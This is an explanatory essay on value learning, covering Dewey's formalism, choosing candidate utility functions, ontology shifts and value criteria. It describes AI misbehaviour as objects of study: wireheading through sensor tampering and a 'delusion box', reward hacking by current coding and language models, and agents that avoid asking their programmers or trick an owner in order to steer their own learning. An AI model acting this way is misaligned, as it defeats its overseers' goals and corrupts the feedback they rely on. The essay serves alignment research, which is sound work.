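# Choosing the Class of Utility Functions for a Value-Learning AI

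## What a class of candidate utility functions is

A value-learning AI, or value learner, is an agent that begins without knowing its exact goal. Its designers give it a set of possible goals, each written as a utility function, and a rule for judging from evidence which is correct. The agent acts on the probability it currently assigns to each goal and revises these probabilities as it learns more. Each possible goal is a candidate, and the set is the class of candidate utility functions. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) called the set a pool and gave value learning a mathematical form that later work still uses.

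Designers choose the class before the agent has learned anything, and their choice limits what the agent can ever learn. They hope the class contains the intended utility function V, which would represent what they or the users want, if such a function exists. They cannot simply check whether the class contains V, because a designer who could write V down would have little need for a value learner.

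### Utility, probability and possible worlds

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent rarely knows for certain what an act will lead to, so it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the act, and adds up the products. The total is the act's expected utility, and an agent that follows expected utility theory picks the act with the highest total.

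The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it means staying dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the three outcomes are instead worth 4, 2 and 8, their order is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it. Two candidate utility functions can therefore rank the outcomes identically and still give different acts the highest expected utility, because the sizes of the gaps between outcomes also matter.

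An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before taking a piece of evidence into account, and its posterior is the set it holds afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the agent updates by setting the probability of every possibility that the evidence contradicts to zero and rescaling the rest so that they sum to one. Often the evidence contradicts no hypothesis outright but is more likely under some than under others. The agent then multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever evidence the agent sees.

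A possible world is one complete way things could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces the notion through a woman at her desk, whose situation is part of larger ones in her house, her city and the Earth, up to a situation that includes everything. In value learning, "everything" includes facts about what people want, so two worlds can have the same weather, soil and prices but differ in what one gardener would like to grow. Uncertainty about the goal then becomes uncertainty about which world is the actual one. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 21* summarise the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of value learning, which assigns probabilities to worlds and then to values given each world.

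### Why let an AI learn its goal

The obvious alternative is to write the goal by hand. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) considers a superintelligent system whose goal is to find a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human. That goal does not rule out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people as test subjects, though the designers would object to all of these.

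Soares attributes the problem to dimensions missing from the goal. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested building a system that recognises happiness from faces, voices and body language, then having a more intelligent system produce as much of it as possible. Soares considers three quantities: how many human-shaped objects appear happy, how large they are, and how much they matter morally. Hibbard's goal covers only the first. A strong optimiser therefore ends up making tiny animatronic figures, which take few resources to build and so give the highest count. Soares quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who wrote that a system that optimises only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Patching the goal helps little, because if the designers insist on real humans, the system may drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it may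 stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly.

Soares observes that nobody can write down by hand what makes a patch of video a cat, yet trained systems recognise cats. Perhaps a system could learn what is valuable in a similar way. *What is ambitious value learning?* makes much the same case, arguing that machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis in a vast space when it has suitable data. A commenter on that post objected that someone still has to specify which object in the world is the human and how to interpret the human's inconsistent behaviour, and that these specifications can be wrong just as a handwritten utility function can. The objection seems right as far as it goes. The designers no longer have to write V, but they must still write the class and the rule for evidence, and errors there can do similar damage.

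Reinforcement learning is another way to avoid writing an agent's goals by hand. The agent learns to maximise a numerical reward that a person or a program sends it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess agent that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, but one that is intelligent enough finds that it can alter its own sensors to always report the maximum reward, so it no longer needs to win. Researchers call this wireheading. An agent with a fixed utility function over board positions has no incentive to do this, because altering its sensors does not change the board, but somebody has to write that function.

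*Superintelligence 21* contrasts reinforcement learning with value learning using the example of an owner who calls various actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner wants to hear the word as often as possible, so it would gain by tricking the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as a clue to something else that it cares about, and tricking the owner would only make that clue less reliable.

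Present-day systems raise a measured score without doing what the score stood for, though they do not rewire their sensors as the chess agent does. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that leading coding models, given hard problems, often earned their reward by obtaining the answer instead of deriving it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in small text-based environments that had a hidden measure of safety as well as a visible reward. Without any training on the tasks, leading models earned high visible reward but failed on the hidden measure. Further reinforcement learning, on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, did not fix the problem because the models settled on a rewarding strategy before they came across the safe one.

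### Dewey's value learner

Dewey's construction starts with an agent that, at each step, acts and then receives an observation from its environment. An interaction history is the full list of actions and observations, from the first step to the last. Let g be the history so far, a an action the agent is considering, and h a complete history that might result. The agent assigns each h a probability P(h | g, a), given g and given that it now does a.

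A reinforcement learner finds its rewards among its observations. It scores each action by

Σₕ P(h | g, a) · (sum of the rewards still to come in h)

and takes the action with the highest score. This is the pattern of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. Dewey's complaint is that such an agent has expected reward as its goal, and human goals are something else, so it will often work at cross-purposes with people.

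The next step is to remove the rewards and put one fixed utility function in their place:

Σₕ P(h | g, a) · U(h)

Rewards come from outside the agent, and it can interfere with their source. U, by contrast, is a fixed rule that the agent applies to whole histories. Rewriting U would not normally produce a history that scores well under the current U, so the agent has no general reason to rewrite it. Dewey treated this approach briefly. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, have since worked out the mathematics for AIXI with a wide class of utility functions and proved that optimal policies exist. They had to address a problem that the use of rewards had hidden, which is that some of AIXI's hypotheses predict a history only up to a certain point. A designer can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, and must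 then assign a utility to histories that end early, or can treat it as ignorance.

At this stage the designer must still know U. Dewey's last step replaces it with a whole pool of functions, each weighted by its probability given the history:

score(a) = Σₕ P(h | g, a) · Σᵤ P(U | h) · U(h)

The agent takes the action with the highest score. The parts of the formula are these:

- Σₕ adds over every complete history h that could follow from the present.
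- P(h | g, a) is the agent's forecast: how likely h is, given the history so far and the action.
- Σᵤ adds over every candidate U in the pool.
- P(U | h) is the probability that U is the correct utility function, given everything that happens in h.
- U(h) is the value of h according to that candidate.

P(U | h) depends on the complete history, including the future. The post *value learners and wireheading* explains why with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich and does not know whether its customer is at home or at work. The drone can find out at a small loss of utility. Dewey's agent judges each future by the probabilities it would hold in that future, so a future in which it learns the address and flies there scores well, and finding out is worth the loss. If it used its current 50/50 probabilities instead, both addresses would score the same and finding out would look like a waste.

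The same post also notes that the inner sum, Σᵤ P(U | h) · U(h), takes a history and returns a number, so it is itself a utility function over histories, like the one in the previous step. Formally, then, some agent with a single fixed utility function could do anything a value learner can do. The pool is useful because it lets designers describe that function indirectly, through candidates and evidence, when they could not have written it out.

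The agent's advantage over reinforcement learning depends on P(U | h). Everitt and Hutter show this with a chess agent that has two candidate utility functions, both of which give 0 to a neutral position. The correct one, with probability 2/3, gives −1 to losing, and the other, with probability 1/3, gives +1. Suppose the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1. If its rule for evidence takes the report at face value, only the second candidate fits, so that candidate's probability rises to 1. The agent therefore expects a utility of 1 from losing, because it can steer the evidence towards the goal that is easier to satisfy. To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow only actions whose predicted rewards match what the agent's beliefs about the candidates imply. The agent then cannot expect any action to shift those beliefs in either direction. The expected utility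 of losing is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, likewise holds that the problem of agents manipulating their own value learning can be fully solved when they use probabilities over utility functions, though that design may be too restrictive.

None of this settles which utility functions should be in the pool. Dewey said his agents could learn any initially unknown utility function if designers told them what counts as evidence about it. The notes in *Superintelligence 21* list the choice of value functions, and of a prior over them, as questions for further research. A reader in the discussion asked why anyone should expect to produce a pool that includes an adequate function. Five years after Dewey, Everitt and Hutter still listed "find suitable classes" as an open question.

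### A greenhouse with three candidates

Suppose an AI assistant has to plan its owner's greenhouse and has three candidate utility functions for what the owner wants. U1 assigns value to tomatoes, U2 to variety of plants, and U3 to the owner's enjoyment of the greenhouse. The assistant can fill the greenhouse with tomatoes (plan A), plant a mixture (plan B), or put in flowers and seats (plan C). It starts with a prior of one third for each candidate.

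| Plan | U1: tomatoes | U2: variety | U3: enjoyment | Average with equal priors | Average after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tomatoes only | 10 | 0 | 3 | 4.33 | 3.1 |
| B: mixed planting | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.33 | 6.2 |
| C: flowers and seats | 0 | 6 | 10 | 5.33 | 8.2 |

With equal priors plan B wins. It is the favourite of U2 only, but neither of the other candidates rates it badly.

One evening the assistant sees the owner sitting in the empty greenhouse. Under its rule for evidence, this observation has a likelihood of 0.1 if U1 is correct, 0.2 if U2 is and 0.7 if U3 is. Since the priors are equal and the likelihoods happen to sum to one, the posteriors are also 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Plan C now averages 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2, compared with 6.2 for plan B.

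The assistant could also have reasoned about that evening in advance. Before it looks, the chance of seeing the owner there is the average of the three likelihoods, one third. If the owner does not appear, the posteriors become 0.45, 0.4 and 0.15, and plan B still has the highest expected utility, 6.4. A policy of waiting and then choosing therefore has an expected utility of 1/3 × 8.2 + 2/3 × 6.4 = 7.0, against 6.33 for planting at once. If the assistant had scored both futures with its original equal weights, it would have given the same policy 6.0 and judged waiting to be worse than planting at once, which is the same problem as in the drone example. Dewey's formula gives 7.0, so the assistant waits as long as the delay reduces expected utility by less than about 0.67.

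Every number here depends on choices that someone made before the assistant started, and those choices raise three questions about the class. The first is how wide it should be. If the owner cares mostly about the heating bill, this assistant can never learn that by watching, because none of its candidates reflects it. But if the class held every conceivable function, there would be countless explanations for why the owner spent an evening in a chair. The second is what rule should tie each candidate to the worlds in which it is correct. The assistant took sitting in the greenhouse as a sign of enjoyment because its designers supplied likelihoods that made it one. They could have had it use the owner's words or purchases instead. The third is how diverse the candidates should be, meaning how far the class should rule out any single outcome that is nearly best for all of them. If all three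 candidates had rated plan B at 9 or more out of 10, the assistant could have planted on the first day and would have had little to gain from watching the owner further.

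## What the candidates assign value to

The greenhouse assistant compared three plans, so each candidate only had to assign three values. An assistant in the real world can foresee far more outcomes than its designers could list, and every candidate must assign a value to each one. The designers therefore have to choose the candidates' domain, which is the kind of thing they take as input. A candidate that favours tomatoes could score the camera images the assistant receives, the plants in the assistant's model of the greenhouse, or whatever the owner means by "a good crop". These inputs don't always match. Taping a photograph of tomatoes over the lens changes the images but not the plants, and a model that describes the greenhouse in terms of molecules may contain nothing that corresponds to a good crop.

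A model's ontology is the kinds of things that make it up, such as atoms, people or pixels. Much of the difficulty with domains is that an agent's ontology can change as it learns and may never match its users'.

### Histories of actions and observations

Dewey's candidate utility functions score complete histories of actions and observations. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, points out an advantage of defining utility on observations alone. The set of possible observation sequences stays the same even if the agent replaces its entire theory of the world, so the utility function remains defined.

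However, such a function rewards appearances, so it encourages wireheading. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent overwrite its own observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) sets out their argument. The agent gets a reward of 1 at every step inside the box and an average reward of r, which is less than 1, outside. If p is the agent's probability that the box exists, seeking the box is worth at least p, while ignoring it is worth at most p·r + (1 − p). With r = 0.8, seeking the box is the better choice once p exceeds about 0.83, and the agent can bring p as close to 1 as it likes by exploring.

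Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, concludes that most sets of goals cannot be stated in terms of observations. That holds for goals written directly as patterns in what the agent sees, but a function of the whole history can do more. Hibbard shows how to build one from a hidden fact z that the designer cares about:

U(h) = Σ_z P(z | h) · u(h, z)

Suppose the greenhouse owner cares about a beehive that no camera covers. If the hive has a 0.9 chance of being alive given history h, and a living hive is worth 10 and a dead one 0, then U assigns h a value of 9. An agent that maximises the expected value of this U chooses the same actions as one that values the hive directly. It gains nothing by taping a picture of bees over a camera lens, because the history includes the taping. But to write this U, someone must first write u, which takes the hive as an input,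 and have a model that includes the hive.

Wyeth and Hutter allow AIXI a wide class of utility functions, requiring only that they be continuous. This means that histories with a long enough shared beginning have nearly the same value. Without continuity, an agent may have no best policy. In their example, an agent that first presses a button at step t receives 1 − 1/t. The agent can always get more by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it never presses the button.

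The value a designer gives to histories that break off can reverse the agent's preferences. In one example, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t are weighted by 2^−t, so always playing safe is worth 1. If a broken-off history is worth only the reward the agent had received by then, always taking the risk is worth 2/3. The designer can instead treat the missing probability as ignorance and assume the worst continuation. The smallest reward is 1, so even the worst continuation gives 1 at every step. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it to playing safe in the same environment.

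### States of the agent's own model

Hibbard proposes letting the agent learn a model of its environment and defining utility on the model's internal states. His first example has three bits that change over time. The agent observes two of them and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. The bits follow a regular pattern with a 1% chance of deviation at each step, so the agent has to keep watching the two visible bits to guess the hidden one. A delusion box would hide those visible bits from the agent and lower its expected score, and Hibbard proves that the agent will not use the box. This protection depends on the agent needing to observe, which it would no longer need to do in a fully deterministic environment once it had learned the pattern.

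The designers have to write this utility function before the agent learns the model that the function refers to. Hibbard proposes that they supply descriptions, such as text, images or tables of numbers, which the agent matches to structures in the model it learns. For "John Smith is healthy", the agent must find structures that match John Smith and his health. If nothing matches, or several things do, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard expects that people who build agents for the physical world will know enough about it to write descriptions that match.

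A match can also hold at first and fail later, as in an example from Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*. Programmers want a system to produce diamond. Using an atomic model of physics, they label training outcomes by the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, and they hard-code a tool that finds the atoms in the system's initial world model. Later the system develops a better physics, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool looks for atoms as basic objects and finds none, so every outcome gets the same score.

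Let p be the probability the system gives to the new physics, c the constant score it assigns to every outcome there, and d(a) the diamond it expects from action a if atoms are basic after all. The expected utility of a is

p · c + (1 − p) · d(a)

The first term is the same for every action, so d(a) alone determines the ranking, however small 1 − p is. At p = 0.999999, two plans that differ by a million tonnes of real diamond tie on the first term, and the system chooses between them based on a difference of one atom in a physics it considers almost certainly false.

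The tutorial *ontology identification* extends the case with an imaginary agent, AIXI-atomic, that can only consider universes made of classical atoms. When the agent sees evidence of nuclear and quantum physics, the simplest explanation left to it is probably an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside that computer. According to the tutorial, giving zero probability to all universes made of quarks leads to the same behaviour as giving them all the same utility.

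In a value learner with several candidates, the same failure would be harder to notice. A candidate that has lost its inputs adds an equal amount to every action's score, so the other candidates determine the choice between any plans they rate differently under the new physics. This is true even if the agent is 90% sure that the candidate without inputs is the correct one, so V could be in the class, have most of the probability, and still have almost no influence on what the agent does.

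The obvious repair, redefining a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, does not settle which nuclei count. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons but some have eight, and the original goal did not specify whether to include the heavier kind. The tutorial compares this to meeting chimpanzees for the first time with a concept of "person" that had only been used to tell humans from rocks. How much chimpanzees matter is a moral judgement that more physics or biology does not settle. The agent could ask its programmers, but the same change in its model of the world may have left its definition of "programmer" matching nothing. The tutorial also predicts that the problem will appear long before any new physics, as soon as an agent reorganises its internal representation to save computation.

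### Carrying a utility function to a new ontology

De Blanc proposed a systematic way to make the translation. His models have a finite number of hidden states, a fixed set of actions and a fixed set of sensor readings. He looks for a map φ that assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the average of the old utilities under that distribution.

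To choose φ, de Blanc also introduces a map from the old model back to the new one and requires that each model can be used in place of the other. One can translate a state from the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and for sensor readings. De Blanc adds up the discrepancies, using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

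De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. He ran the search ten times from random starting points. The second column of this table shows the best map, with probabilities rounded. The last column applies that map to a different goal, added here for comparison, in which the old squares were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

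| New square | Old square under φ | Utility for "stand at the right end" | Utility for "the further right the better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

For de Blanc's goal, the intuitive answer is to go to the new right-hand end. For the other goal, the map also affects how much each step is worth. Each step near the middle is now worth half as much as a step at either end, but someone who cared about distance might prefer an even scale of 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. De Blanc's criterion can't account for that preference because it depends only on what the two models predict. It would also settle the question of heavy carbon by how the atoms behave, not by what anyone wanted from diamond.

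De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only finite-state models, becomes computationally intractable for large ones, and does not address agents whose sensors have changed. He presented it as a starting point, and four years later Soares still described the problem as unsolved.

### The human's ontology or the AI's

A designer who wants an AI to learn values from a person's behaviour has to choose whose ontology the candidate utility functions use. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, normally uses the AI's ontology and treats the person as if they planned with the AI's model of the world.

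Suppose the greenhouse owner sows only under a waxing moon because she believes it draws seedlings up. In the assistant's model, the moon has no such effect. If the candidate utility functions are defined on that model, the assistant can conclude either that she values sowing under a waxing moon for its own sake, which is wrong, or that she is making a mistake. To predict her mistakes reliably, it needs an account of what she believes about the moon and what she wants in a world where the moon works that way, so it has to learn her ontology anyway.

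The alternative is to define the candidates in the person's ontology from the start. The agent is then uncertain both about how the person divides up the world and about what they value in it. If it planned inside the person's model, it would sow by the moon too. To use its own better predictions, it needs a map like de Blanc's φ from its own states to the person's, and this map has to be far more powerful than one that can handle a corridor. *The AI is the model* gives the example of a man who wants to go to the gym. His wish is not a specific state in the AI's "native ontology", the model with which the AI predicts best, so the AI has to view his atoms at a suitable level of abstraction to find any wish.

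John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that this difficulty remains even for an ideally rational person. People value things that they infer rather than directly observe, such as trees, cars and the happiness of strangers. They care about the actual state of these things, not just their beliefs about it. But the things are variables in a person's own model of the world, and some may correspond to nothing real. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, for example, and it is unclear what an AI should do for that person if there are no ghosts. If the AI uses the person's model, it may predict badly, and if it uses its own, the inputs to the person's values may be undefined.

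Asking people to rank outcomes does not avoid the problem. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds, some of which contain a genocide. The person ranks a world low if mass graves appear in its news but otherwise doesn't notice the genocide, so the AI learns to keep the killing out of the news. Behaviour is no better a guide to how much someone values the happiness of people they will never affect, because none of their choices depend on it.

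Some concepts do translate. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about a pair of observables but explain them with different hidden variables. They prove that the first agent can be certain its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever the second agent's is, only if two conditions hold. The variable must account for everything the two observables have in common, and it must be possible to work out the variable from either observable alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, since any large chunk of the gas reveals it, and once it is known, one chunk gives no further information about another. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. Wentworth and Lorell point out that humans and neural networks already seem to share many concepts, which suggests that "tomato" will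 often translate. The sincerity of a stranger's smile seems less likely to, because few separate parts of the world reveal it.

Perhaps the AI could translate for its users by answering questions about its own model in their terms. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, examine whether training can make those answers honest. In their running example, an AI reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and its developers ask whether the sun was shining. The developers cannot observe this, so their feedback cannot depend directly on it. An agent that reports what it believes can then score the same as one that predicts which answer the developers would rate as true. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent, even if all the feedback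 is correct. The theorem leaves open how likely honesty is, and it does not cover methods that examine the agent's internal workings.

### Rewards that fail in one model or the other

A person and a robot can share an ontology and still disagree about how the world works. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) starts from what the person expects the robot to do, such as reach one state and never enter another. The person picks a reward function that would produce this behaviour in their own model of the robot. The reward function is misspecified if some optimal policy for it in the robot's model violates one of those expectations.

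Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that for some pairs of models, every reward function the person would accept is misspecified. In their proof, a robot faces two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The person believes the left switch leads to the safe state, but the right one does. To get the behaviour they expect in their own model, the person must reward pressing left more than pressing right, which sends the real robot to the unsafe state. A reward that sent the real robot to safety would look wrong to the person. The expectation "reach the safe state" carries over from one model to the other, and Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the robot infer and satisfy expectations instead.

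This example depends on the paper's formalism, which assigns rewards to actions taken in states. The robot takes no actions once it reaches an end state, so no reward can be given for arriving. A utility function that assigns 1 to safe end states and 0 to unsafe ones would make the person's imagined robot press left and the real robot press right, which would satisfy the person in both models. The theorem is only that such pairs of models exist, and a different domain removes the conflict in this pair.

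The switches also show that a class can have many candidates and still not contain V. The class of all rewards for pressing left or right is infinite, but V is about where the robot ends up. No reward in the class expresses that, and adding more of the same kind would not help. Suppose the robot does not know the wiring and can consult a diagram for a small loss of utility. The diagram is well worth reading under V but worthless under any single reward in the class, because the reward for pressing a switch is the same however the switches are wired.

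Designers can respond by including candidates stated in more than one ontology and treating each translation of a goal as a separate candidate. "Diamond, including heavy carbon" and "diamond, excluding heavy carbon" would then both remain candidates until someone chooses between them. Another option is to keep the narrow domain and let the correct candidate vary from world to world. "Reward left" would be correct in worlds where the left switch is safe, and "reward right" in worlds where the right switch is safe. The rule that determines which candidate is correct then has to include the distinction that the candidates can't express.

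## The criterion that says which candidate is correct in which world

The robot with two switches needs a value criterion, a rule that picks out the correct candidate in each possible world. Without one, an agent can't learn anything from a list of candidates, because no observation counts for or against any of them. *Desiderata for a model of human values* (2015) criticizes Dewey's definition of a value learner for giving neither the designers nor the AI a way to judge whether a utility function is correct.

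### Worlds instead of histories

Nick Bostrom's version of value learning, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the criterion a place of its own. In a notation close to Armstrong's, the agent scores an action a by

score(a) = Σ_w P(w | e, a) · Σᵤ P(C(U) | w) · U(w)

Here w is a possible world, e is the evidence so far, a is the action, and C(U) is the statement that U is the correct utility function. The agent weights each possible world by its probability given the evidence and the action. Within each world, it averages the candidates, weighting each by the probability that it is correct there. What the agent learns changes only P(w | e, a). The designers fix the value criterion, P(C(U) | w), in advance. "Correct" means only what they have programmed the agent to treat as correct, and Armstrong does not assume that there are moral truths for the criterion to match.

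Dewey's formula uses P(U | h) instead, where h is a complete history rather than a world. *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* defines reward learning as a map from histories to probabilities over reward functions. That definition covers every learning algorithm, including one that tracks no fact about what anyone wants. To use Bostrom's form, the designers have to specify which fact about the world makes a candidate correct.

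The two forms can also lead to different actions. Armstrong remarks that Dewey's paper fails to distinguish between worlds when the agent cannot observe the difference. Suppose the greenhouse owner gives her assistant an unlabelled packet of seed. It contains tomato seed if she wants tomatoes and flower seed if she wants flowers, and the assistant thinks each equally likely. The assistant's job ends before anything sprouts. The crop she wants is worth 10 and the other is worth 0. If each world is evaluated separately, sowing the packet is worth 10, because the seed always matches the candidate that is correct in that world. But both worlds share one history. An agent that scores histories gives each candidate a probability of one half, and the history has a value of 5 under each candidate, so the total is only 5. This agent would rather sow a labelled mixture that has a value of 6 under both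 candidates. To avoid the mistake, it would have to multiply correctness by value within each world before averaging, as Bostrom's formula does.

### Meta-utility functions and ideal targets

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the class and the criterion together a meta-utility function. The Arbital article *Moral uncertainty* gives the example of an agent for which eating cake is worth €8 in worlds where Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and €10 in worlds where Kennedy shot Oswald. Only the designers' rule connects cake with the assassination, but that is enough to give the agent a motive to study political history.

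The motive depends on what other food is available. If cake is the only food, the agent eats it in either case, so learning whether Oswald was the killer is worth nothing to it. Suppose there is also a pie worth €9 in every world, and the agent is 90% sure that Oswald was the killer. Cake has an expected utility of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2, so the agent takes the pie. If it could find out before choosing, its expected utility would be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 10 = 9.1, so it would pay up to €0.10 for the answer.

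Arbital's *Ideal target* defines the ideal target of a meta-utility function as the utility function that is correct in the actual world, or as the expected utility function after the agent has updated on all the evidence it could get. If chocolate is worth €8 in worlds with a blue sky and €5 in the others, its value in the ideal target is €8, because the actual sky is blue. Designers hope that the ideal target is V. If it isn't, more evidence can't help them, because evidence only brings the agent closer to whatever the criterion selects.

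The two halves of that definition usually agree, but they come apart when no evidence can settle the question. In Arbital's example, U1 is correct if a fair quantum coin landed heads and U2 if it landed tails. Someone flips the coin inside a sealed box and then destroys it with explosives. In the actual world one of the two functions is correct. Yet whatever the agent does or sees, it gives heads a probability of one half, so it values every outcome at

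0.5 · U1 + 0.5 · U2

and behaves exactly like an agent with that one fixed utility function. If a destroyed die decided between the greenhouse assistant's three candidates, the assistant would plant the mixture at once, because the mixture has the highest average. The sight of the owner sitting in the greenhouse would change nothing, and neither would her objections.

Designers could accidentally produce the same effect with a criterion that refers to something nobody can find out. Bostrom's form also lets P(C(U) | w) lie between 0 and 1 in a fully described world. As Armstrong notes, the agent then stays uncertain even after it has collected all the morally relevant information. Such uncertainty gives an agent no reason to ask questions or wait for answers, which matters for whether it will let people shut it down.

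### What could make a candidate correct

*Superintelligence 21* describes several criteria. Yudkowsky proposed that the correct values are whatever people's words refer to when they discuss the concept in question. In the greenhouse, the tomato candidate would be correct in worlds where the owner's phrase "a good crop" refers to tomatoes. This presupposes that the phrase refers to something definite, even in cases the owner has never considered, and the heavy carbon problem suggests that it often won't. The agent must also be able to find the owner and her speech in its own model of the world.

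The criterion also needs a causal assumption. A value learner must model the word "friendly" as an effect of friendliness, or it will have a reason to trick its owner into saying it. One reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 21* objected that a machine could equally conclude that the word itself makes an action a positive example, and that it should therefore force people to say it. Both models fit the same recordings, so the designers have to supply the right one.

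Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that the correct utility function is the one a simulated person would report after reflecting with enormous computing power and the ability to make copies of himself. This criterion doesn't depend on what anyone actually says. The designers define the simulated person mathematically, as the simplest system that matches detailed data collected from a real human. Once the data are collected, the answer is a mathematical fact and is the same in every possible world. The agent is uncertain about the result of a calculation too long to run, and it can't change that result by tricking the real person afterwards.

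This proposal assumes that the simplest system matching the data is a faithful copy, even in conditions very unlike those of the recording. It also assumes that people who reflect for that long, with copies of themselves for company, reach conclusions the original person would accept. Their final report must be a utility function whose terms the AI can find in its own ontology.

Under Bostrom's "Hail Mary" proposal, the agent defers to the values of another AI elsewhere in the universe, and infers those values by modelling other civilisations without contacting them. The proposal assumes that some of those civilisations manage to give their AIs values directly. Another reader observed that if they all relied on the Hail Mary, there would be no values to copy. The proposal also assumes that an alien AI's values would suit humans.

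A more familiar idea is that the correct candidate is the one that best explains what people do. *Desiderata for a model of human values* examines a 2015 proposal of this kind by Sezener, who models a human as an agent that maximises a sum of rewards. The learner considers every program that could generate those rewards, gives shorter ones more weight, and calculates the probability of each given everything the person has seen and done. Designers could use these probabilities directly in Dewey's formula. No computer can calculate them exactly, though approximations may be possible.

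Sezener's criterion assumes that each person has a single reward process, with a reward function that stays the same throughout life. *Desiderata for a model of human values* questions both assumptions. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it, and people's values change. People also extend their values to new situations. American law once gave landowners control of the air above their land "to an indefinite extent, upwards", which became incompatible with air travel once there were aeroplanes. The law then limited how far up ownership reached, presumably because landowners lost little and flying became possible. A reward function that merely fits past behaviour doesn't explain why people valued owning the air, so it doesn't show how they would revise the rule.

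### When an agent gains by steering its own learning

Dewey claimed that an agent with coherent probabilities cannot purposely shift them. The reason is a short piece of arithmetic. If the agent may hear an answer o, the probability it expects to give a candidate U afterwards is

P(U | o) · P(o) + P(U | not o) · P(not o) = P(U)

An agent that expected the answer to favour U would already have raised its probability for U.

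The arithmetic assumes that the agent's actions don't affect which candidate is correct, and a badly chosen criterion can violate that assumption. Armstrong illustrates this with an agent that is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers first. Suppose it has worked out that they would say "cake". If it asks, it will value only cakes and will bake one, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, its criterion leaves the split unchanged, so it causes three deaths, for a utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It therefore avoids asking. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause only one death, it would want to ask and would sacrifice some utility to get the answer.

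This agent judges each future by the values it would hold in that future, as the sandwich drone did, but it still goes wrong because, under its criterion, the programmers' answer makes cake correct. If the answer were only evidence of something already true, an agent that could predict the answer would have no uncertainty left to exploit. This distinction matters in practice because people's answers are easy to influence. Armstrong mentions leading questions, questions timed for when people are tired, and the trolley problem, in which people react differently to two formally similar cases.

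Armstrong's first condition rules out the simple form of this behaviour. For every candidate U and every action a,

E[P(C(U)) after a] = P(C(U)) now

where E is the agent's present expectation. Asking may still move a probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1, provided the agent considers the two equally likely.

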